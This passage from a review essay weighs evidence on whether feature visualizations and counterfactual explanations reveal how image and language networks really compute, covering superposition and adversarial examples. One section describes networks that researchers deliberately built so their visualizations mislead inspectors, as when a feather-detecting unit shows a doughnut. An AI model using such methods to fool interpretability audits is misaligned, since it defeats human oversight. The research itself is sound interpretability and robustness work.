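Suppose a search avoids all of this and finds the true maximum of a unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked how well someone could then predict the unit's response to other inputs. (They also built a network with deliberately misleading visualizations, and compared how an ordinary network processes optimized and natural images.)

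They treat a unit as a function f that takes an input with d numbers, each between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect search that returns four things:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

A *decoder* D is any rule that predicts the whole function from the inputs with the lowest and highest activation and the activations at those two inputs. It could be a formula, or a person looking at pictures. A decoder's score is its largest error on any input.

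A decoder can ignore the pictures and always predict the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2. Since f always lies between f_min and f_max, this prediction is never off by more than half the range.

Their main theorem is that for many kinds of function, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder D and every function f of the given kind, there is another function f′ of the same kind with Φ(f′) = Φ(f), on which D is wrong by at least (f_max − f_min)/2 somewhere. The proof needs only two simple functions:

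```
    Function A                     Function B
1.0 |                     *    1.0 |           * * * * * *
    |                   *          |         *
    |                 *            |       *
    |               *              |     *
    |             *                |   *
0.0 | * * * * * *              0.0 | *
    +----------------------        +----------------------
      0        0.5        1          0        0.5        1
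```

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a search can return the same four things for each. But at x = 0.5, A is 0 and B is 1. A decoder has to make the same prediction for both, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 on one of them. (The flat stretches tie for the minimum or maximum, but a very slight slope would break the ties and hardly change the error.)

The same pair of functions shows that a decoder isn't even guaranteed to tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. A large enough neural network can compute either function exactly, so knowing that f is a neural network doesn't help. The table gives the results for each kind of function.

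| What the user knows about the function | Can they predict its value, exactly or closely? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that minimizes expected error on some data | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
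| It only rises or only falls (monotonic) | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum plus a constant (affine), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means there is no guarantee, and the possible error varies. For convex functions, the proof shows only that a decoder can be wrong by a quarter of the range, because a convex function can't take the shape of B.

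An example explains the row for affine functions with several inputs, which may look surprising because these functions are so simple. Both f = x₁ and f = 1 − x₂ reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. This failure comes from the limit on each input, which pushes the search into a corner of the allowed square. The input found there shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty could help. With the size penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used, and no other limit, the best input for a weighted sum is w/(2λ), which is exactly proportional to the weights w.

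### What the theorems don't rule out

The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every function of a given kind, but they don't show that visualizations mislead people about the networks that training produces. For each function a decoder gets right, there is another it gets wrong, and the proof doesn't establish how often training produces either one.

The row about networks that minimize expected error doesn't close this gap, because it requires only that *some* data would lead to each function. The proof starts with A and B and constructs data to fit them, so it doesn't show that a network trained on photographs could contain both. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the worst case. They argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn through training, which is fair, but simple functions aren't necessarily common.

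Scoring decoders by their largest error also hides some differences between them. A decoder that draws a straight line from the minimum to the maximum has a largest error of 0.5 on A or B, the same as the midpoint guess. But its average error is 0.25, against 0.375 for the midpoint. So the extremes help here, though no decoder could get the average error below 0.25 on both functions.

People also do better than chance with real networks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants studied images optimized to activate part of a classifier and then chose which of two photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but natural photographs helped them more than optimized images did. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the task was also fairly easy, because one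 photograph had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that anyone who predicts one function better than chance from its visualization must do worse than chance on another function with the same visualization, and that nobody knows how to tell in advance which function they have. That's true across all possible functions, but if training rarely produces the misleading ones, a person could still be right most of the time.

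They also checked whether simpler units are easier to understand, as the table would lead us to expect. For 84 units in GoogLeNet, they measured how sharply the search changed direction in its first steps. People tended to understand a unit better when the search turned less (rank correlation −0.36). But how far the whole path strayed from a straight line was almost uncorrelated with understanding (0.02), so they treat the finding as preliminary.

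Defenders of feature visualization can also reply that they never meant people to rely on the maximum alone. Olah and his co-authors wrote in *Feature Visualization* that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and recommended combining it with other tools. They also noted that dataset examples can show what activates a unit weakly or moderately, while optimization generally shows one extreme. In the drawing above, a single observation at x = 0.5 is enough to tell A from B.

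The choice of natural examples matters, though. Many researchers look only at the photographs that activate a unit most, but Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ near those points. A user who wants to know how a unit behaves in general needs examples from the whole range of its activations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend pairing visualizations with dataset examples, and using the visualizations to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them. Olah and his co-authors did this when they checked the fur detector against photographs.

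## The case that it depends on the constraint and the claim

On a third view, the same optimization can produce an explanation or an attack, depending on the constraint the researcher imposes and the claim they draw from the result. Researchers have debated this most directly over *counterfactual explanations*, which show a person the smallest change to an input that would have altered a decision.

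### Two names for one formula

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, take their main example from Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations for people subject to automated decisions. A bank's model turns down an applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. Browne and Swift write the search for such an explanation as

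x* = argmin over x′ of d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′ ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original input, f is the classifier, y′ is the new output and d measures how far x′ is from x. The same formula defines an adversarial example. In practice, many programs solve a version with a penalty:

x* = argmin over x′ of [ d(x, x′) + λ·d′(f(x′), y′) ]

where d′ measures how far the output is from the one wanted. Browne and Swift ask why a single procedure should enlighten a loan applicant in one case and baffle experts in the other.

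Wachter and her co-authors noticed the overlap and suggested two differences. First, they argued that attackers use a poor measure of distance, which spreads tiny changes over many pixels, while a good explanation changes only a few variables. Browne and Swift reply that other researchers fooled networks on most images by changing a single pixel, and that nobody learns anything from that pixel. Second, Wachter and her co-authors argued that altered images don't come from a "possible world". But attackers have printed such images, photographed them with cheap cameras and still fooled the classifier.

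Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in whether what changes has a meaning people understand. An applicant knows what income is, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to anyone. To explain an image classifier this way, we would need to describe the change in terms of internal units with known meanings. They imagine a network that labels a picture "building" because a unit that responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32, but would have labeled it "car" if the activation had been 0.87. This doesn't help much with feature visualization, though, because the purpose of feature visualization is to find out what a unit responds to.

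Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the difference between the two is conceptual and doesn't depend on the kind of data. Researchers have attacked models that use tables of meaningful variables, and others have produced readable counterfactuals for images. Freiesleben's main distinction is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual can be classified correctly. If a classifier of handwritten digits were always right, the nearest image to a 3 that it classified as a 9 would be a real 9. This classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing.

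A smaller difference, according to Freiesleben, is that a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different output, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. Suppose a model ignores gender, but the search returns an application with both a higher salary and a different gender. An attacker wouldn't mind the extra change, but an applicant would think gender was one of the reasons for the decision.

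### One loan and two small changes

In Freiesleben's loan example, the applicant would have got the loan with a higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan, but could also get it by inventing two pets. We can see how this might happen with a simplified model that computes

score = salary in thousands of pounds + 5 × number of pets

and approves anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant with a salary of £30,000 and no pets scores 30. A raise of £10,000 would bring the score to 40, and so would two pets.

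The choice of d determines which of these the search returns. If d adds up the changes, the raise counts as 10 and the pets count as 2, so the search returns the pets. Wachter and her co-authors suggested dividing each change by how much that variable typically varies between people. If that is 10 for salary and 1 for pets, the raise counts as 1 and the pets still count as 2, so the search returns the raise, even though the model is the same.

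Everyone would accept the raise as a sensible explanation. The pets are harder to classify. Freiesleben would call them an adversarial example if the applicant is still a bad risk, because the model then gives the wrong answer. Browne and Swift would presumably call them an explanation, since people understand what pets are. They say that a counterfactual that names race or gender still explains a decision, even if it only gives us a reason to reject that decision. An auditor would be more interested in the pets than in the raise, because the pet term affects every applicant who owns a pet. That means it isn't a dormant pathway, and the bank probably doesn't know about it.

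So neither criterion shows whether the model normally uses the thing that changed, which is what the auditor needs to know. The non-robust features in the relabelling experiments mean nothing to people, and attacks that insert them cause errors, yet networks use them on ordinary photographs. Freiesleben's criterion also applies only where a true answer exists. A single unit has no correct activation, so the criterion can't be used to decide whether an image optimized for that unit is an attack. Browne and Swift point out that even for loans, the model's decision determines who gets the money, which leaves no independent fact to check it against.

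Keeping the change small doesn't solve the problem for images either. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and searched for images that a standard CIFAR-10 classifier assigned to a given class with over 90% confidence. The images they found varied along about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions. By the same measure, real photographs of a class vary along about 10. The starting noise also varies along nearly every dimension, so the search can evidently reach the class while keeping almost all of that variety. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that, for any class, every image lies very close to one that the network confidently assigns to that class. If they are right, an altered image's closeness to the original is little evidence of what the network normally responds to.

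They found the same with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Images optimized to match a string of random letters varied along about as many dimensions as images optimized to match "a photo of a bedroom".

### Storing more features than dimensions

*Superposition* is the best-developed explanation for why one search could find both normal mechanisms and weaknesses in the same network. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores 100 features, some must overlap and interfere.

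A network can store more features than it has dimensions, with little error, if few features are active at once. In the smallest example, a network stores two features, a and b, in a single number h = a − b. It reads a as max(0, h) and b as max(0, −h). When a is 0.8 and b is 0, both readings are correct. When both are 0.8, h is 0, so both readings are wrongly 0. If a and b rarely occur together, such errors are rare.

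Larger networks can also learn a negative bias, a constant that cancels weak interference. In the earlier example of 1,000 overlapping features, an ordinary image that fully activates ten of them adds 0.5 to the target's reading. A bias of −1 cancels that, but not the 5 that the attacker adds. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) makes a similar point about theoretical results on superposition. These results show that a layer is reliable on average over inputs chosen without regard to the feature directions, but an adversary uses those directions to choose inputs.

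So an attack can consist entirely of genuine features and still mislead us about the target. Each of the 1,000 features may be one the network normally uses, such as a texture or a curve, and only their overlap with the target is unintended.

### Gorton and Lewis's four lines of evidence

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis argue that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. The first of their four lines of evidence is that superposition could explain six known facts, including that attacks on one network often work on another and that robust networks are easier to interpret. This is the weakest of the four, because people knew all six facts before anyone proposed the explanation.

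The second comes from a toy network that squeezes 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx,  x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Because the features are known, Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition directly. They divided the sum of the squared weights in W by 20, which gives roughly the number of features stored per dimension. They trained 30 networks and varied how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten, because rarer features lead to more superposition. They then attacked each network with changes limited to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 when they calculated the attacks from the weights.

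Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, like a and b above. Gorton and Lewis don't explain why. One possible reason is that each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has very few overlaps to combine.

Making features rarer also changes the inputs, so the second experiment doesn't isolate superposition. The third experiment keeps the inputs the same and changes the training instead. Networks trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks that Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one. But robust networks were often harder to attack than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

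For the fourth, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Nobody knows the network's true features, so they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that tries to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The autoencoder made smaller errors on more robust classifiers. They take this as evidence of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it. But activations that vary in fewer ways should also be easier to rebuild, whether or not any features overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also say in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that untested confounds limit what this result shows about superposition.

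Gorton and Lewis also checked whether attacks activate many features at once, as their account predicts. In the last stage of ResNet18, an attack that took repeated gradient steps raised the average number of active dictionary entries from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. They suggest that repeated steps are better at exploiting interference deep in the network. The autoencoder might also use more entries because the attacked activations are unlike those it was trained on.

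### Support and objections since then

The best support comes from Stevinson and colleagues, who predicted what attacks would look like before running them. When they gave a small network as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attacks failed. They also tested whether shared interference explains why attacks work on more than one network. When the input features were independent, different networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks on one worked on another.

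They then added a narrow layer just before the output of an image classifier. They used only the output weights to predict how an attack that makes the classifier mistake a truck for a car would affect the scores of the other eight classes. With a two-dimensional layer, their predictions had a 0.89 correlation with the actual effects, although this classifier labeled only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation was 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that vulnerability requires it.

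Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, report the main contrary result. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it, but they found that the number of features sometimes grew as networks became more robust. They estimated this number from an autoencoder as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is entry i's share of the total activation. If 50 entries are equally active, F is 50. With two classes to tell apart, adversarial training raised F to as much as double. With ten classes, F fell by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones.

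This counts against the claim that more features always make a network easier to attack. It counts less against the view that the arrangement of features matters. Bereska and colleagues warn that F depends on the quality of the autoencoder and is better for comparing networks than for counting features.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the toy experiment and proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition by making networks drop fragile features. Elimadi made 70 of 100 features non-robust by scaling them to a thirtieth of the size of the others, and the adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70. But it would have been surprising if the networks had kept them, because an attack scaled to the average input could easily overwhelm features that small. The experiment also covered only levels of sparsity at which adversarially trained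 networks consistently drop more features.

A second study, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), extended the autoencoder result to GPT-2 Small, a language model. After adversarial training, the autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower, and 26% fewer features were active on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Elimadi also counted the connections needed to reproduce each model's behaviour on this task. The ordinary and robust models both needed 1,000 connections to recover 85% of it, but the ordinary model needed 16,000 to recover 95%, while the robust one needed 2,000. So activations that are easier to rebuild don't always come from a mechanism that is easier to isolate.

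Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody yet knows how common this link is in deep networks. That seems right. Gorton and Lewis have identified a way for genuine features to produce a misleading result, but they have not shown how often it happens in the models that people audit.

### Fixing the test in advance

A weakness of the third view is that "it depends" fits any outcome. Its defenders can credit the constraint when an optimized image is informative and blame it when the image misleads. In the loan example, a researcher who had seen both results could pick whichever measure of distance gives the one they prefer. To avoid this, the view needs a test, chosen before the search, that could classify a result as misleading.

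The prediction by Stevinson and colleagues is a good example to follow because the classifier's output weights determine it before the attack, and because it can fail, as it very nearly did with ten dimensions.

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that an optimized input shows how the toy unit normally computes. Before the search, they could record which terms are active on natural inputs and decide to accept the claim only if those terms supply at least half of the response. They would reject the claim for the result at (5, 5), where the normal term supplies only a fifth of the response, and accept it for the result found with x₂ held at or below 1, where that term supplies all of it.

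In a network with superposition, the same test would compare the target feature's own activation with the interference from all the other features. In the example with 1,000 overlapping features, the whole response comes from interference, so the claim fails. But this test requires a list of the network's true features, which nobody has for a real model, and autoencoders give only an estimate. A practical test has to use something researchers can measure without that list. For example, they could check whether an optimized image activates the same units in each layer as natural images that produce the same response. They could decide in advance how much mismatch to allow, based on how much those natural images differ from one another.

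## Are optimized images processed like natural images?

Geirhos and colleagues ran a similar test on the standard method of feature visualization. Through most of the network, its images produced activations no closer to those of photographs of the right class than unrelated photographs did. The method adds several constraints that change which images the search finds, and we need to understand them to judge how much this result counts against it.

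### How the search turns noise into a picture

The search starts from random noise and changes it by gradient ascent. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps for most of its images. Most of the images maximize the activation of a *channel*, a set of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image.

Without added constraints, the search returns an image full of fine, meaningless texture. Olah and his co-authors found that a long search usually brings out some of what the neuron detects, but the texture still dominates. They don't fully understand why, though they think an important cause is that many layers skip pixels as they move across the image. For example, a filter that reads three neighbouring pixels and moves along by two reads pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each affect two outputs, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 affect only one, so the gradient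 tends to be larger at every second pixel. Over many steps, this alternation builds up in the image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* also attributes the texture to networks' sensitivity to fine patterns, which they can use to classify ordinary images.

The simplest way to limit the buildup of fine texture is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image a little at every step. But this also suppresses edges, which are fine detail that networks use.

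Random transformations are more selective. Before each step, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that works in only one exact position is then no longer enough. Suppose a unit's weights alternate between +1 and −1 from one pixel to the next, and the image alternates between light and dark to match. A shift of one pixel puts every light pixel on a negative weight, so the response falls from its maximum to its minimum. If both alternate in stripes 16 pixels wide instead, the same shift misplaces one pixel in 16 and reduces the response by only an eighth.

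The last ingredient is to store the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine (a *Fourier representation*). The program adjusts these waves instead of the pixels, and scales them so that each step changes the broad waves more than the fine ones. It can still produce any image, but it reaches broad shapes faster than noise. Without this representation, the pictures in *Feature Visualization* developed more slowly and looked worse. Olah and his co-authors couldn't tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads to different local maxima.

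These constraints greatly reduce the response. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) measured this on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Removing the random transformations from the Fourier method raised the average class score from 3.22 to 12.4 and moved the images further from photographs of the class. So the images that researchers publish as a unit's "maximum" can produce a response well below the highest possible one.

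### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested the units in the last layer of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). Each of these units stands for one class, so it is clear what it should respond to. They fed the network visualizations and photographs and compared the activations at every layer using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if sorting a layer's units by activation gives the same order for both images, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

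Two photographs of cats don't produce identical activations either, so they scaled the results:

score = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between a class's visualizations and photographs of that class. r_same compares photographs from the same class, and r_diff compares photographs from different classes. If r_same were 0.5, r_diff 0.3 and r_vis 0.32, the score would be 0.1, meaning that a cat visualization would correlate with cat photographs only slightly more than an airplane photograph does.

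The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Visualizations often produce much larger activations than photographs, but this alone can't explain the low scores, because ranks don't change when all the activations grow in proportion.

Differences in how a model processes optimized and natural images matter least in the earliest layers. These layers respond to edges and colours, and two photographs of cats may have few of these in the same places. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization could differ from photographs in such details. Differences in the middle layers matter more. Olah and colleagues describe some of these layers as responding to parts of objects, and a good picture of what the cat unit detects should activate the same paw and ear detectors as a real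 cat.

Agreement in the later layers doesn't show that the model processes optimized images like natural ones. The search maximized the activation of a unit in the last layer, which gets its input from the layers just before it. Any image that activates this unit strongly, including a successful adversarial example, must activate some of the units that feed it, whatever happened in earlier layers. Similarly, the toy unit outputs 5 both when x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 0 and when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3.5. Comparing only the outputs would show perfect agreement, even though the whole response in the second case comes from the dormant term.

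Even so, Geirhos and colleagues go too far when they conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". They tested one method on the class units of one network. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* show hidden channels. These have fewer layers before them, so there are fewer places where the search could take an unusual route.

Passing the test wouldn't prove that a method is reliable. Geirhos and colleagues compare the test to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but can't show that a patient is healthy. Suppose someone adds an imperceptible pattern to a photograph of a cat to raise the cat score. The altered photograph would activate nearly the same units as the original in most layers, so it would probably pass, even though a person couldn't see or learn anything from the pattern.

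### A feather detector that looks like a doughnut detector

The same researchers also built a network whose visualizations have nothing to do with its behaviour on photographs. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that appear during a visualization search. This is easy because the search starts from noise and never produces anything much like a photograph. A new unit A combines the three:

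A = max(0, F − k·(1 − E)) + max(0, D − k·E)

where k is a very large number. On a photograph, E is 1, so the second term is zero and A equals F. During a search, E is 0, so the first term is zero and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but anyone who visualizes it gets a picture of a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1. The network's top-1 accuracy, the share of test photographs for which its first choice is correct, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. The small loss came from errors by the classifier, which was right 99.49% of the time. With a slight change to the circuit, they could make the units display any picture, including the Mona Lisa.

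In another version, which needs no classifier, they added computations to a layer of ResNet-50, a different image-recognition network. These computations stay at zero on photographs and become active only when activations exceed the range that photographs produce. They form a dormant pathway like the toy unit's second term, but one added deliberately. All 512 units in the layer then gave almost the same visualization, and accuracy didn't change. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) replaced visualizations in networks including vision transformers, without changing the networks' architecture or much reducing their performance.

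All of these networks were built to deceive, so they are not evidence that ordinary training produces such units. They are a practical example of the theorem that two functions can share their extremes and differ elsewhere. They also show that good accuracy on photographs doesn't guarantee that a visualization is reliable.

### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

Another way to test optimized images is to check whether they give people correct expectations about a unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ten participants studied nine optimized images that activated part of GoogLeNet strongly and nine that activated it very little. They then picked which of two photographs activated it more strongly, and were right 82% of the time, as mentioned earlier. When they studied photographs instead of optimized images,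 they scored 92% and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment with 23 participants found a wider gap, 72% against 91%. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the scores fell to about 64% and 73%. Experts did no better than beginners, and units researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

A defender of feature visualization could object that this task doesn't test the method's main advantage, separating causes from correlates. Someone who mistakes a fur detector for an eye detector will still usually choose the right photograph, because fur and eyes tend to appear together.

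In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that should expose such mistakes. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each. In one copy, they covered the 90-by-90-pixel square that mattered most to the unit's activation, and in the other, the square that mattered least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to fur and not to eyes should do better than someone who confuses the two.

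The study used 323 crowdworkers. With no example images, they were right 60% of the time, because they could often guess that the main object matters. They scored 67% with optimized images and 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of examples, including a mixture of photographs and optimized images, which is close to what Olah and his co-authors recommend. The simple rule of picking the copy that leaves the main object uncovered scored 63% without any examples. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

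The task is limited because a square of fixed size may cover several features at once, and scores varied a lot between units. Still, even if optimized images separate causes from correlates better than photographs do, the people in this experiment got no measurable benefit from it.

### Searches that stay closer to photographs

Since then, several groups have tried to improve the pictures by keeping the search closer to natural images. Fel and colleagues found that on a vision transformer, the Fourier method put far more energy into fine waves than photographs have. They didn't see this in older networks. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Their method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases. Fine texture can still appear, but only as strongly as in a typical photograph.

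They then showed the images to six other classifiers. When the images had been made for a standard vision transformer, these classifiers recognised the intended class in 48% to 84% of MACO's images and 25% to 62% of the older method's. By the reasoning Crawford and colleagues used to sort attacks, MACO's images are less likely than the older method's to depend on a quirk of one network.

Fel and colleagues also gave 174 people the task with covered squares, using class units from three networks. People who saw MACO's images did significantly better than people who saw the older method's images. Those who saw the older method's images did not do significantly better than people who saw no images. The vision transformer was harder to understand than the two older designs. Fel and colleagues warn that realistic images aren't necessarily good explanations, and that a picture may need to look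 unnatural to show that a network relies on something it shouldn't. For example, MACO can't show that a network responds to unusually strong fine texture.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph instead of noise. It maximizes

f(x) − λ·‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where f is the activation of interest, x₀ is the original photograph, and h gives the activations in one of the network's early layers. The penalty keeps the network's early processing of the new image close to its processing of the photograph, which works better than keeping the pixels close. A penalty on pixels tends to produce faint patterns all over the image.

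The paper repeated the layer-by-layer comparison with a different correlation measure and averaged the results over all layers. Ordinary visualizations scored poorly, while accentuated images resembled photographs of the target class even more than those photographs resembled one another. This result is partly built into the method, which starts from a photograph and penalizes changes in hidden activations. But it isn't wholly circular, because the penalty applies to only one layer and one photograph, whereas the test uses every layer and many photographs.

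An example from the paper shows why a good score isn't enough. The researchers took a photograph of an iguana and raised the score for "school bus", one of the classes it activated least. The search added features of a school bus, although the network had detected none in the photograph. To prevent this mistake, the paper recommends showing only the regions that contributed to the original activation.

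In the paper's human experiment, participants predicted which of two photographs would activate a unit, in cases where the usual examples were a poor guide. They scored 50.3% with no explanation, 55.9% with strongly activating photographs and 58.4% with accentuated images. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but each average has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 2.5-point difference is weak evidence that accentuated images help more than photographs.

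*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximization with a search for an image whose hidden activations have the same distribution as those of a set of reference photographs. It compares two sets of activations by sorting both and averaging the squared differences. If a channel's activations are 3, 1 and 2 in the new image and 0, 5 and 1 in the photographs, it compares 1, 2, 3 with 0, 1, 5 and gets (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. This discourages images that repeat one motif everywhere, because they would have too many high activations. For hidden units, the method also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit, so that grass behind an animal doesn't end up in the image for an animal detector.

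The table shows how often CLIP, which had no part in making the images, recognised the right class. ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32 are vision transformers.

| Network | Real photographs | VITAL | MACO | Fourier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.11% | 66.62% | 12.87% | 6.73% |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.78% | 68.17% | 3.93% | 1.67% |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.83% | 55.97% | 17.53% | 10.30% |

The 58 participants in a study also rated VITAL's pictures higher and described them more accurately. So the method has largely solved the problem of making recognisable pictures, but it is less clear how much we can learn about the network from them. Their content comes from photographs that someone selected, and for a class unit these are photographs of the class. It also wouldn't mean much if VITAL passed the test of Geirhos and colleagues, because the search already optimizes something close to what the test measures.

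The scores for MACO are also hard to reconcile. Görgün and colleagues report that ResNet50 recognised only 29.43% of the MACO images made to maximize its own class scores. In the earlier paper, *other* classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the MACO images made for a related network. The networks and settings differ, but the gap is large enough that it would be unwise to trust a ranking of methods from a single paper.

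### Recent work on vision transformers and language models

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, from May 2026, replaces the single best image with a sample of many. If p(x) is the probability of an image among natural images and s(x) is how strongly it activates a feature, the method draws images from

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(β·s(x))

A larger β favours stronger activations. Suppose 90% of natural images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 2. With β = 2, these groups make up 42.6%, 31.5% and 25.9% of the sample. A user sees both strong and moderate examples, whereas maximization would show only the strongest. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images. The paper also criticises the usual practice of collecting photographs above a threshold, because a slightly different threshold can change which ones appear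 and what the feature seems to mean.

Sampling with this formula avoids activating dormant pathways, because an image that never occurs naturally has p(x) = 0 and so never enters the sample, however strongly it activates the feature. The toy unit's second term would stay inactive for any β. This is useful for explaining normal behaviour, but a user looking for hidden weaknesses would miss them. Since nobody knows p(x), the researchers approximate it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and use the feature's activation to guide it. They tried this on features of DINOv3, a recent vision transformer. As with the BigGAN patches, some of what appears in the pictures may come from the generator and not from the network.

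For language models, the penalty on surprising tokens serves the same purpose as a smoothness penalty for images. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) adapts an attack method that uses gradients to guess which token swaps will help and then tests them. The adapted method uses several penalty weights at once, so it returns prompts ranging from fluent to garbled. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar compared these prompts with the natural texts that activate a unit most, and they present the method as a way to explore how a model responds to mildly unusual prompts.

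Prompt searches get stuck more easily than image searches. When Cardoso and colleagues tried to activate features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, the prompts they optimized in parallel often ended with very different activations. If a feature responds only to one word, a search that can only add tokens at the end may just repeat that word, even when a better result would need different text before it. Their method, ADAPT, therefore starts from several groups of prompts and keeps them separate. It beat three earlier methods across layers and types of feature. A weak result from one run may therefore be due to a poor search and be little evidence about the feature.

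Fluent text doesn't guarantee normal processing either. One method from Graham and colleagues keeps the tokens with the strongest activations and has another language model rewrite the text around them. The prompt becomes easier to read, but the same few tokens may still produce most of the activation. Replacing those tokens with others that fit the new text equally well would test this directly. If the activation disappears, the surrounding text didn't cause it.

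## Do masks keep evidence or create it?

A mask that hides parts of a photograph can add evidence as well as remove it, because the network still receives some value for every hidden pixel, and the search determines where those values go. A mask is therefore not necessarily safer than an image built from noise, even though it starts from a natural input.

### Deleting and preserving

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set out two searches. In both, a mask m gives each pixel u a number m(u) between 0 (fully replaced) and 1 (kept). The deletion search looks for the smallest change that makes the score for a class collapse:

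m* = argmin over m of [ f(x, m) + λ·Σ(1 − m(u)) ]

Here f(x, m) is the classifier's score for the class after the mask has been applied to photograph x, and λ is the price of each deleted pixel. The preservation search looks for the smallest part of the photograph that keeps the score high:

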